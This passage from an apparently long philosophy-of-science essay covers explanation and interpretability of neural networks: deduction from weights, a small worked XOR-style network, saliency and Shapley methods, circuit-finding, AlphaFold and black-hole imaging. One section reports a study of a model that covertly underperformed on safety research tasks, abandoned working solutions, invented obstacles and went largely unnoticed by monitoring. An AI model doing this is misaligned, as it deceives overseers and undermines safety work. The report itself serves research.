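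The formula deals less well with the Demeter myth. Replacing "Demeter" with "Artemis" changes neither the myth's length nor its fit with the data, so the score stays the same. If ties are allowed at a maximum, this replacement doesn't show that the myth is easy to vary. If ties are forbidden, even the explanation by the Earth's tilt might fail, because someone could reword it without changing its length or meaning. People would first have to decide which changes are genuine, because the formula provides no way to tell. Elton makes a similar point about hard-to-vary explanations in general, arguing that without some limit on the permitted changes, anyone can turn any explanation into any other.

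*A Measure of Arbitrariness in Abductive Explanations* (2014) treats part of an explanation written in a formal language as arbitrary if other names would do equally well in its place. Suppose an explanation requires a visitor. If Dan is the only visitor on record, the explanation has to name Dan, but if the records don't limit who the visitor was, any name will do and that part of the explanation is arbitrary.

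This works because a small set of formal records determines which replacements still explain the observation. Scientific theories are rarely written as formal records, but people can make the same comparison by hand. The myth explains winter just as well if they replace Demeter with Artemis, whereas almost nothing is left to explain the seasons if they reduce the tilt of the Earth's axis to zero.

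## Explaining why a neural network behaves as it does

People who study a neural network rarely have to wait for a test, because anyone who has its weights can run it on a new input or change one number inside it and run it again. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* points out that a network consists entirely of mathematics and code, so there is not the usual gap between a theory and the material things it describes. Researchers fail to predict what networks will do mainly because networks are so hard to understand.

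*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes the study of neural networks as a reversal of normal science. Physicists look for equations that describe what they observe, whereas people who study networks have the equations from the start and do experiments to understand them.

### Deducing an output from the weights

In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue that neural networks are already explainable in Hempel's sense. Their example is a network that sorts mammograms, X-ray images of the breast, into four grades of tissue density, because dense tissue is a risk factor for cancer. In a hospital trial, its grades matched those of experts 90% of the time. On their account, someone can explain why the network graded an image as dense by deducing the grade from the numbers in the image, the arrangement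 of the network's 18 layers, all its weights, and the rule that it chooses the most probable grade.

The list would be enormous, but Erasmus and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter. Suppose a magnet pulls a steel ball across a table, and someone explains this by the law that magnets attract steel. A physicist could replace that law with several detailed laws of magnetism and motion, and add facts about friction and distance. The new explanation is harder to understand, but it still implies that the ball will move. In their view, complexity can make an explanation impossible to understand, but it remains an explanation. People who ask for "explainable AI" often have an explanation already and want one they can understand.

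It is less clear whether the derivation meets R2, the demand for general laws. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, doubt that a network is an instance of a law. The network's formula is general in the sense that it gives an output for every possible image. But it describes only one set of weights, and retraining the network changes the formula.

The answer seems to depend on what is being explained. The fact that the formula gives 0.93 for a certain image is a truth of arithmetic, like 7 × 8 = 56, so deducing it requires no law of nature. The fact that a hospital computer displayed the word "dense" at noon is about a physical event. Deducing it requires laws about how currents flow through transistors, as well as facts about how engineers built and programmed the machine. Such a derivation can satisfy R2, but the same laws apply to every program the computer runs,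 so they do not help anyone understand this one.

In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez (2019) holds that traditional explanations of opaque networks are impossible. Such explanations have to be true, which requires access to how the network works, and Páez thinks that nobody has this access. Developers use random numbers in training, and nobody can trace a particular success or failure to a particular path through the layers. Páez therefore wants researchers to aim directly at understanding, using simplified models that may be partly false, as physicists do when they ignore friction.

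Randomness in training is not a good objection to the deduction. It makes the weights hard to explain, but they stay the same after training, and the same input gives the same output. A chatbot picks its words partly at random, but an engineer can record the random numbers and add them to the premises. Páez has a stronger point about who needs the explanation. Doctors and parole officers who use a network are not going to become computer scientists, so a derivation that is useless even to computer scientists will not help them.

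### A network small enough to understand

A very small network can show the difference between deducing an output and understanding it. Jurafsky and Martin (2020), in *Speech and Language Processing*, work through one with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each of which is either 0 (off) or 1 (on). Two nodes in the middle layer calculate

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂) and

*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1),

where "max(0, …)" means that a negative result becomes 0. The output is

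*h*₁ − 2*h*₂.

(Jurafsky and Martin also turn negative outputs into 0, which makes no difference to the results below.)

| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Output | Output if *h*₂ is set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Each row is a complete deduction of an output from the weights and the input. But a reader can predict all four outputs without arithmetic by using the rule that the output is 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise.

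To do this, the network uses the node *h*₁ to count the inputs that are on. The node *h*₂ is 0 unless both are on, in which case the network subtracts 2 from the count, leaving 0. So *h*₂ seems to cancel the count when both inputs are on. If so, setting *h*₂ to 0 should change the output only in that case. As the last column of the table shows, the output for two active inputs then rises from 0 to 2, and the other three outputs stay the same.

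This account helps explain why the network needs a middle layer, which the arithmetic alone does not. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a single node could not perform the same task. Such a node gives 1 if *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b* is greater than 0, and 0 otherwise.

1. It must give 0 when both inputs are off, so *b* cannot be greater than 0.
2. It must give 1 when only one input is on, so *w*₁ + *b* and *w*₂ + *b* are both greater than 0.
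3. Adding these two, *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* is greater than 0.
4. Since *b* is not positive, *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* is at least as large, so it is greater than 0 too. The node therefore gives 1 when both inputs are on, which is wrong.

If each input alone is enough to turn the node on, both together must also turn it on. Something else has to cancel that case, and in the small network *h*₂ does.

The one-sentence description does not hold for every input. If both inputs are 0.5, then *h*₁ is 1, *h*₂ is 0 and the output is 1, although neither input is fully on. More accurately, the output rises with the sum of the inputs until the sum reaches 1, and then falls at the same rate. Someone who checked the simpler description on only the four rows of the table would find no error. A description of a large network can also pass every check and still be wrong, because people can check it on only a tiny fraction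 of the possible inputs.

### What exactly is opaque?

People who call a network opaque may mean that they don't understand how it learned, how it computes its outputs, or what it has learned about its subject.

Nobody has to explain how the small network learned its weights, because its inventors chose them. A training program would have started from random weights and, depending on what they were, might have swapped the roles of the two middle nodes. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* lists this sensitivity to the starting weights as one of three reasons why people do not understand training. The others are sensitivity to the training data and feedback, in which each adjustment depends on the errors that the current weights produce and changes the weights from which the next adjustment starts. Removing these features would mean training networks in a fundamentally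 different way, so some of the opacity may be permanent.

Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, divides knowledge of how a program computes into three parts. A person has *functional* transparency if they know which algorithm the program follows, such as "count the active inputs and subtract 2 if both are on". They have *structural* transparency if they know how the code carries out that algorithm, here through *h*₁, *h*₂ and their weights. They have *run* transparency if they know what happened in a single run, on particular hardware with particular data. This knowledge would matter if a faulty chip had produced the wrong output.

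Someone can have one of these without the others. Ordinary software can also be opaque. For example, scientists build climate models by joining many smaller models and adding patches that have no theoretical basis but make the combined model run. A scientist may be able to read every line of such a model and still not know what algorithm it follows as a whole.

Boge has argued that explaining how a network works does not explain what it has learned. Engineers could know a great deal about how the network trained on retinas passes numbers between its layers and still not know which features of the eye it uses to tell men from women. To find out, they would need to connect those numbers with anatomy, using knowledge from outside the network.

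### Saliency maps, LIME and Shapley values

A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a trained model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. Most such methods score each part of the input by how much it mattered to the output. An explanation's *faithfulness* is how accurately it describes what the model relies on.

A *saliency map* highlights the pixels that matter most to a network's output for an image. The simplest kind scores each pixel by how fast the output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. For the formula *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, the scores are *w*₁ and *w*₂. In the small network, the scores depend on the input. When both inputs are on, a slight increase in either one lowers the output by the size of that increase, so each input gets a score of −1, whereas each gets +1 when both are nearly off.

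LIME makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple formula that approximates the model for inputs close to the original. *Shapley values* adapt the mathematician Lloyd Shapley's method for dividing a team's winnings among its members, with the parts of the input as the members. Each part's score is the average change in the output when that part is added, over all possible orders of adding the parts.

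The small network shows what can go wrong. Suppose both inputs are on, and compare this with both being off.

- If *x*₁ arrives before *x*₂, it raises the output from 0 to 1.
- If *x*₁ arrives after *x*₂, it lowers the output from 1 to 0.
- The average of +1 and −1 is 0, so *x*₁ gets a score of 0. By the same reasoning, so does *x*₂.

A network that ignored both of its inputs would get the same scores. The scores are calculated correctly, since they add up to the difference between the two outputs. But they could mislead a person into thinking the inputs don't matter, even though switching off either one changes the output from 0 to 1.

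Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024) that this is a general problem. Their theorems cover methods, such as Shapley values, that are *complete* (the scores add up to the difference between the output and some baseline) and *linear* (the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their scores). For a class of models as varied as neural networks, using such scores to infer how the output would respond to a change in the input may be no better than guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on suitable inputs. In the small network, that means switching off one input and looking at the output.

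Shapley values describe a model well if it simply adds up separate contributions from its inputs, so the theorems do not show that the scores always mislead people. But a person who could tell whether an opaque network works this way would already know a good deal about it.

Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed two experimental checks in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A network's weights store what it has learned, so an explanation of what the network relies on should change if the weights do. The first check replaces the trained weights with random ones, either all at once or layer by layer, and compares the saliency maps before and after. The second trains another network on the same images with shuffled labels, which leaves no real connection between image and label to learn. That network's maps should also differ from those of the original network.

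According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), Adebayo and colleagues observed that the attribution maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, did not depend on the network's weights or training data. Such a map may outline a bird convincingly, but if a network with random weights gives the same outline, the map is no evidence that the trained network recognised the bird by its shape.

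*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this, reporting that the results of the weight check depend on the images. If each image contains a single object in the middle, for example, a map may highlight that object whatever the weights are, because there is little else to highlight. The researchers built images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. On these images, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object for each network, and its maps clearly differed from those of a random network.

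This result supports the method for those tasks but does not show that people can rely on it elsewhere. The researchers could recognise a correct map because they had decided in advance which object determined the label. With an ordinary network, nobody knows what the correct map is, which Schuster and Boge call the *ground-truth problem*. They suggest checking that each method gives similar explanations in similar cases, and then that different methods agree. They accept that this is not conclusive, because the methods could all agree and still be wrong.

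Schuster and Boge note that the most faithful explanation of a network is a complete description of it, which nobody can understand. Any explanation that people can use has to leave things out, and it should be judged by whether the omissions matter for their purpose.

### Testing claims about the inside of a network

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to work out the algorithm that a network has learned and find where in the network each step happens. The account of *h*₁ and *h*₂ does this for a small network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of the field requires its explanations to be causal and falsifiable. They also distinguish *behavioural* faithfulness, where the explanation gives the same outputs as the network, from *explanatory* faithfulness, where its intermediate steps also match. A table of the small network's four outputs is behaviourally faithful, but an explanatorily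 faithful account must also have steps that match *h*₁ and *h*₂.

They also state an assumption that the field depends on, which they call the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*: people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they learn to handle new cases. The principle assumes that these algorithms are intelligible, and it is hard to test because a failure to understand a network would not refute it, since someone else might succeed later. In Popper's terms, it works as a research programme, to be judged by the testable explanations it leads to.

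Researchers can test these explanations by intervening on the network, as in setting *h*₂ to 0. Kevin Wang and colleagues did this with a real language model, GPT-2 small, in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced this to 26 of its attention heads, components that move information from one word to another. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others reduce the model's attention to repeated names, and others copy the remaining name.

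When researchers disabled the attention heads that copy the name, the model still did fairly well because other heads copied it instead. This complicates the test, because if disabling a part changes nothing, the part may be irrelevant or may have a backup.

A more sensitive test swaps values between two runs. Researchers run the network on one input, replace the value of one node with the value it had for another input, and check whether the output changes as their explanation predicts. Consider two explanations of the small network:

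- **Counting:** *h*₁ is the number of active inputs, *h*₂ is 1 if both are on, and the network subtracts 2*h*₂ from the count.
- **Logic:** *h*₁ indicates whether at least one input is on, *h*₂ indicates whether both are on, and the output is on if the first is true and the second is false.

Both explanations give the right output for all four input combinations. To distinguish them, researchers can run the network with both inputs on but set *h*₂ to 0, its value when only one input is on. The output should then be 2 under the counting explanation and 1, the value for "on", under the logical one. It is 2, so the counting explanation passes and the logical one fails. But if the researchers treat every output above a half as "on", both explanations pass, and the logical one also passes every other swap. Whether an explanation passes therefore depends on how precisely people require it to match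 the network.

Another kind of test measures how well a description of a node predicts its *activations*, the values it takes for different inputs. Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated this in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023). They showed GPT-4 passages of text with the activations of one neuron (node) in an older model, and GPT-4 wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then used only that description to predict the neuron's activations for other passages, and the description was scored on how closely the predictions followed the real values. Most descriptions scored poorly. Of about 300,000 neurons, just over 1,000 had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, where 1 is perfect.

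A middling score is weak evidence for a description, because a wrong description can get one. For the four inputs in the table, *h*₂ takes the values 0, 0, 0 and 1. The description "on when both inputs are on" predicts these perfectly. "On when *x*₁ is on" wrongly predicts 0, 0, 1 and 1, but its predictions still have a correlation of 0.58 with the real values. Even a perfect score is evidence only about when a node is active, not about how it affects the output. Finding its effect requires intervening on the node.

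### Several explanations that pass

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many explanations pass the same tests in networks small enough to search thoroughly. They trained one such network to do the same task as the small network above, but with two middle layers of three nodes each. Then they followed the two strategies that researchers use on large networks.

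The first strategy is to find a *circuit*, a part of the network that can do the task when everything else is removed, and then work out what its nodes do. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that did the task perfectly. To interpret a circuit, they assigned each node a logical operation, such as "both inputs are on", and required the node's activations to agree with that operation. On average, each circuit had about 536 interpretations that met this requirement.

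The second strategy starts with a proposed algorithm and searches for nodes that behave like its steps when someone swaps values between runs. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms. Both passed, and there were 159 ways of matching them to the network. In total, the researchers found more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another because they involved different algorithms or placed the steps in different parts of the network.

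Larger networks allowed even more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues increased the nodes in each middle layer from two to five, the typical number of explanations from the circuit strategy rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but not to one. They also trained a much larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

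Nobody has done such a count for a large language model, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem might not arise there in the same form. Some of the variety may be less troubling than it sounds, because if a network does the same calculation in two places, two circuits can each correctly describe part of it. Different algorithms attributed to the same nodes are harder to excuse, and preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one.

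How much this matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. An engineer who wants to change the network's behaviour can use any explanation that correctly predicts the effect of the change. Physicists likewise choose whichever of Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics is more convenient. A person who wants to know what the network really does needs more than an explanation that passes the tests. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. It would also help to look for an intervention for which the remaining explanations predict different results, as the counting and logic explanations do for the output of 2.

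### How much of a network should people try to explain?

Since late 2025, researchers in mechanistic interpretability have disagreed openly about the field's aim. Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that their team had given up trying to completely reverse-engineer networks. They now choose a task with a measurable result that matters for safety, try the simplest method first, and look inside the model only as far as doing so helps.

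The team had worked on *sparse autoencoders*, which break a network's activity down into a large number of features that people can often label, such as "French text". In early 2025 it tested whether these features helped to detect harmful requests. The results were disappointing, because a *linear probe*, a simple weighted sum of the network's activations, did better. The probe detects harmful requests without showing how the network represents harm, so in this case the less intelligible method was more useful.

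*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Leo Gao of OpenAI, defended the older aim of fully understanding how networks work. Gao thinks a person who knows the cause of a fault is better placed than one who has only removed its symptoms. Gao and colleagues had just reported some progress in *Weight-sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025). They trained language models in which nearly all the weights had to be zero, so that each node had few connections. One model learned to close quoted text in computer code with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The researchers found a handful of components that did this. The model could still do the task when they disabled everything else, but not when they disabled those components.

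These models are far more expensive to train than ordinary ones of the same ability, so the result is stronger evidence that a network can be intelligible than that the networks people use are intelligible. But findings from 2026 suggest that ordinary networks may be easier to understand than most researchers had supposed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the standard view, that a single neuron mixes several unrelated concepts, is mostly wrong. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have a single main job, if one counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) reports that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

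If these findings hold for other models, they remove one of the main reasons for thinking that full understanding is out of reach, but they don't supply that understanding. Someone who knows that *h*₁ counts active inputs and that *h*₂ detects when both are on would still need the weight of −2 to see why the output is 0 in the last row. A language model has a vast number of such connections, and its behavior depends on how the neurons work together.

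The two camps agree that claims about networks have to pass tests, but they disagree about whether understanding is a separate standard. Nanda's team thinks an explanation that improves no measurable result is worth little time. This policy exposes false understanding quickly. However, people can measure progress only on problems they have thought of, while an understanding of the mechanism, like Boltzmann's picture of a gas, can also help with new ones.

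### A measured gap with no known cause

A case from November 2026 shows how much a company can learn by testing a model's behavior without understanding it. OpenAI's *Covert Underperformance on Safety Research Tasks* (2026) reports that its model GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. To measure the problem, OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks, presented either as safety research or as research to make models more capable. It completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety framing and about 16% under the other. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

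Because the tasks were matched, the comparison supports the causal claim that presenting the work as safety research lowers the model's score. OpenAI also found that the gap grew during *reinforcement learning*, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, but it did not find the exact cause. Its monitoring systems had mostly missed the behaviour, so even the pattern was hard to notice without a deliberate experiment.

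With enough computing time, someone could deduce each of the model's answers from its weights, its inputs and the random numbers it used. The gap would follow from these deductions, since it is only a difference between two averages. But the deductions would not show what the worse answers have in common or why the earlier model had no gap. Friedman's complaint about brute facts applies here on a large scale, because people would be left with a separate fact for each of thousands of derivations.

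OpenAI found that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. Many of the tasks invited such doubts, for example teaching models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI says that openly refusing many of them would arguably have been right. The idea that the doubts caused the drop is easy to understand, because people also do poor work on tasks they disapprove of. But the association could also arise if something else the model learned in training produced both the doubts and the poor work, as a change in the atmosphere produces both a falling barometer and a storm.

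Researchers could test the explanation in the same way as the claim about *h*₂. If they found the activity inside the model that corresponds to its doubts, they could suppress it and see whether the gap closes. They could also produce that activity during an ordinary coding task and see whether the model's score falls. Unless such an experiment succeeds, the doubts remain a how-possibly explanation of the gap.

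## Learning about the world from an opaque model

Many scientists who use neural networks are interested mainly in proteins, tumours or galaxies, rather than in the networks themselves. They hope to learn something about these things from a model that predicts them well.

Accurate prediction without understanding has drawbacks, which Boge and Mosig illustrate with the history of scurvy. In the eighteenth century the naval surgeon James Lind showed that lemons cured the disease, and the British navy later gave them to all its sailors. But for more than a century the remedy sometimes failed and nobody knew why. Suppliers had boiled the juice, stored it in copper or replaced the lemons with West Indian limes, and each of these changes reduced the amount of vitamin C. The failures made sense only after chemists identified the vitamin in the early 1930s. Until then, the rule that lemons cure scurvy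 was usually right, but people could not tell from it which changes would make the remedy fail.

### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and it folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what it does. Biologists can easily find the order of the amino acids, but measuring the shape may take months or years. *Understanding biology in the age of artificial intelligence* (Lawrence, El-Shazly and colleagues, 2024) points out that biologists cannot work out the shape from the chemistry of each amino acid alone, because the shape depends on how all the amino acids interact.

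AlphaFold 2, a neural network that DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts a protein's shape from the order of its amino acids. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 proteins whose shapes biologists had measured. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, a database now holds predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins, and AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and with small molecules such as drugs. Two of AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

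A protein folds into its shape gradually, as the chain bends and its parts attract and repel one another. AlphaFold predicts the final shape without describing those steps or forces. Boge and Mosig quote the science writer Philip Ball, who wrote that AlphaFold "doesn't so much solve the protein-folding problem as evade it". AlphaFold relies partly on evidence from evolution. If two amino acids tend to change together across related proteins, they probably touch in the folded protein. This is a good reason to expect contact, but it does not explain how the chain brings them together.

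AlphaFold's success shows that the final shape of many proteins can be predicted without simulating every step of folding, even if people cannot follow how the model does it. Stephen Wolfram has suggested that some natural processes have no such shortcut, and Lawrence and colleagues think this may be one reason why deductive explanations suit biology less well than physics.

Researchers have since used AlphaFold to learn about more than final shapes. It gives a confidence score for its prediction of each part of a protein. Guo and colleagues (2022) compared these scores with physical simulations of moving proteins and found that they indicate how flexible each part is. Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022) gave AlphaFold candidate shapes and found that its confidence was a good guide to which ones were close to the real shape, which suggests that it learned some of the physics that holds proteins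 together. Boge and Mosig hope that researchers can use the network's activations to narrow down the possible mechanisms of folding. But the result about flexibility depended on the simulations, which already contained the physics that explains why the parts move. Without them, a low score might only have meant that the training data included few similar proteins.

### Is opacity the obstacle?

Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argued that the main obstacle to scientists' understanding a phenomenon with a model is *link uncertainty* rather than opacity. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence connecting the model with the phenomenon.

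Boge and Mosig report that her main example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Households from two groups live on a grid, and a household moves if too few of its neighbours belong to its own group. Even if every household is content to be in a local minority, the groups can end up living in separate areas. How a programmer writes the code for this model makes no difference. To learn about real cities from it, people need evidence that real families choose their homes in roughly this way. Without that evidence, the model offers only a how-possibly explanation.

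Opaque networks can also have a well-supported link to the world. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder 2026) describes a network that searches Hubble Space Telescope images for asteroids. Researchers trained it on 1,488 asteroid trails that volunteers had found. It then flagged 2,487 possible new trails, of which the scientists confirmed 1,701. Nobody needs to know how the network recognises a trail, because astronomers already know why a moving asteroid leaves a streak in a long exposure. By contrast, clinicians have no such account connecting a particular retinal feature with a person's sex. On Sullivan's view, this is why the retina network gives them so little understanding.

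Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart replied that this argument works only for a weak kind of understanding. They accept that scientists can gain objectual understanding from an opaque network. AlphaFold's predictions, for instance, give biologists a much better picture of which shapes proteins take and how these are related. But the predictions do not let them understand why a protein folds as it does. Räz and Beisbart think biologists would also need to understand the network to know that.

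The comparison with Schelling's model supports their reply, because its users know its rule and can look for evidence that families follow it. Clinicians, however, cannot look for evidence about the feature the retina network relies on until they have some idea what it is. Reducing link uncertainty therefore often requires reducing opacity first.

Learning about the world from an opaque model may not require making the model much less opaque. Räz and Beisbart want researchers to know which features a network uses and how it combines them. Boge and Mosig think knowing the features is enough, and they support this with work in particle physics. Physicists train networks to pick out the collisions that produced a certain particle. They can also use the laws of physics to calculate quantities from the raw measurements that help with this task. Adding these quantities to the training data hardly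 improved a network's performance, while statistically removing the information about them ruined it. The network must therefore have been extracting this information from the raw data, although the experiments did not show how.

These experiments show that people can find out what a network has learned without knowing how it works. But the physicists could test only for quantities they had already thought of, whereas the retina network may rely on something that nobody has yet described.

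Sullivan still sees some value in transparency. *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (2022) argues that when mistakes are more harmful, people need more evidence connecting a model with the world and more transparency about its inferences. A hospital should therefore ask for more of both than an astronomer looking for asteroids.

### Opacity and the aims of research

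How much opacity matters also depends on scientists' aims. In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti (2026) discusses *epistemic control*, scientists' ability to check a tool or method against their field's standards and to follow how it reaches its results. It concerns scientists and their tools, so it differs from control of explanation.

Ratti's example is research on the genetics of cancer. Biologists who want to explain a cancer look for a mechanism, which means identifying the parts involved and how they affect one another. An explanation with too many parts is hard to grasp, but machine-learning models tend to predict better when they use more features, so biologists cannot turn the best models into mechanisms. Opacity is not an obstacle for researchers who only want to sort tumours into types, because they can compare the model's types with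 clinical and laboratory measurements without understanding the model.

Ratti also warns that scientists may gradually shift towards the aims their tools serve best. If a model classifies tumours well but gives no mechanism, researchers who use it heavily may come to value classification more and mechanisms less.

Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026), in *From inference to prediction*, describe a pattern that fits this warning. They searched the titles and abstracts of scientific publications from 1990 to 2025 for 255 machine-learning terms and found 4.9 million publications that used at least one. Since about 2015, publications mentioning deep learning (neural networks with many layers) have grown faster than scientific publishing as a whole. In the health and social sciences, publications mentioning linear or logistic regression, simpler methods whose workings people can read directly,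 have grown more slowly than their fields.

This shows a change in methods more clearly than a change in aims. Researchers may use regression without mentioning it in an abstract, and they may use a network to find something they then explain another way.

In black-hole imaging, the aim can be separated from understanding. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world to act like one telescope the size of the Earth. Because there are only a few of them, the data have large gaps, and many very different images would fit. Astronomers fill the gaps with computer programs that assume, for example, that the image is fairly smooth. The analysis is slow. An image of the black hole in the galaxy M87 published in 2024 came from 2018 observations, and future telescopes will collect far more data. Neural networks could speed up the work.

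Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers can trust an opaque network without looking inside it if they meet certain conditions:

- The training data cover a wide range of physical possibilities.
- The astronomers keep track of any bias that their choices may have introduced.
- They have tested the network on cases that other methods have already explored.
- If they want to go beyond those cases, independent methods agree with the network.

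An example from cosmology shows why the training data matter. Researchers trained a network on simulated universes to estimate how much matter a universe contains from data on a single galaxy. Its estimates were accurate to about 10%. But a network trained on the IllustrisTNG simulations failed on galaxies from the SIMBA simulations, and vice versa. It was hard to tell what the networks had learned, so nobody could be sure why they failed.

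PRIMO, a machine-learning method that produced a sharper picture of the black hole in M87, shows why a model's results need to agree with independent ones. Its developers trained it on 30,720 simulated images of black holes, and it uses patterns in them to add details finer than the telescopes can resolve. PRIMO does not use a neural network and is fairly transparent, but Doboszewski and Elder do not trust the added details because no independent method can yet check them. PRIMO also relies partly on earlier results from the same observations, so its agreement with those results is weaker evidence than it seems.

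The simulations are also opaque. Astronomers compared them with eleven observed facts about Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, and no simulation matched all eleven. The cause could be missing physics, a wrong measurement or a numerical error, and they cannot tell which. This opacity is more troubling than that of a network that produces images quickly, because astronomers use the simulations to explain the images.

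The philosopher Helen Meskhidze argues that machine learning can nevertheless contribute to understanding in cosmology, because cosmologists use it alongside simulations that include the physics of how galaxies and larger structures form. Much of the understanding then comes from the simulations, however. An astronomer who meets all of Doboszewski and Elder's conditions has good reason to trust an image of a black hole, but still has to explain why the black hole looks the way it does.

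### Reliable models and faithful explanations

Scientists often try to get such an explanation by applying a post-hoc method to a model. If a network predicts a disease accurately and a faithful explanation shows that it relies on a certain feature, it is tempting to conclude that the feature is part of the disease. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this inference fails even if the model is perfectly reliable and the explanation perfectly faithful. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

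1. Reliability compares the model's outputs with what happens in the world.
2. Faithfulness compares the explanation with the model.
3. A claim about how a phenomenon works concerns its structure, meaning which causes or mechanisms produce it.
4. Neither comparison looks at that structure, and two models can have the same outputs but different structures.
5. So perfect reliability and perfect faithfulness together do not show that the world works as the model does.

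A simple example is a staircase light with one switch at the bottom of the stairs and another at the top. The light is on when exactly one switch is up. Two wires run between the switches inside the wall. Each switch connects to one wire at a time, and the light comes on only if both switches connect to the same wire. Both switches connect to wire 1 when only the bottom switch is up, and to wire 2 when only the top switch is up.

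Let *x*₁ be 1 if the bottom switch is up and 0 if it is down, and let *x*₂ be the same for the top switch. Here are two models of the light:

- **Counting model:** *h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂), *h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1), and the output is *h*₁ − 2*h*₂.
- **Wire model:** *p* = *x*₁(1 − *x*₂), *q* = (1 − *x*₁)*x*₂, and the output is *p* + *q*.

The counting model is Jurafsky and Martin's small network, with the switches as its inputs.

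| Bottom switch | Top switch | Counting model | Wire model | Light | Light after someone cuts wire 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| down | down | 0 | 0 | off | off |
| down | up | 1 | 1 | on | on |
| up | down | 1 | 1 | on | off |
| up | up | 0 | 0 | off | off |

Both models give the right answer in every row, so they are equally reliable. A perfectly faithful explanation of the counting model describes one part that counts the raised switches and another that cancels the count when both are up, but the wall contains neither part. A perfectly faithful explanation of the wire model describes two paths, each active for a different setting of the switches, and the wall does contain these paths. Someone who knows only that both models are reliable and both explanations are faithful cannot tell which explanation describes the wiring in the wall.

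An electrician could find out by cutting wire 1. The light would then stay off when only the bottom switch is up but still come on when only the top switch is up. Setting *p* to 0 in the wire model gives this pattern, but setting *h*₁ or *h*₂ to 0 in the counting model does not.

Oh and Jin describe a medical case in which researchers did find the mismatch. DeGrave and colleagues (2021) studied networks that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Saliency maps highlighted the lungs but also the edges of the image and the markers that show which side is left. When the researchers swapped these markers between positive and negative images, the networks' outputs changed far more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. The explanation was faithful, since the networks did rely on the markers. Relying on them had worked because the positive and negative images came from different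 sources. The networks lost about half their performance on images from new hospitals.

More testing exposed the problem only because the markers stopped matching the diagnosis. Suppose instead that sick patients are positioned differently from healthy ones for X-rays in every hospital researchers can test. A network that relies on position would then make the same predictions as one that relies on signs of disease, however many hospitals they add. To tell the two networks apart, researchers would need an X-ray of a sick patient positioned like a healthy one. They could create one by editing an image, or look for a ward where all patients have to be positioned the same way. Either approach requires knowing something about the disease or about how hospitals take X-rays, which researchers can't get from the model or its explanation.

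If the structure of a scientist's model happens to match the world's, as the wire model's does, a faithful explanation of the model will also be true of the world. But Oh and Jin point out that she would have the same reasons to believe a faithful explanation of the counting model, so if her reasons are just reliability and faithfulness, her belief is true only by luck.

### A reliabilist reply

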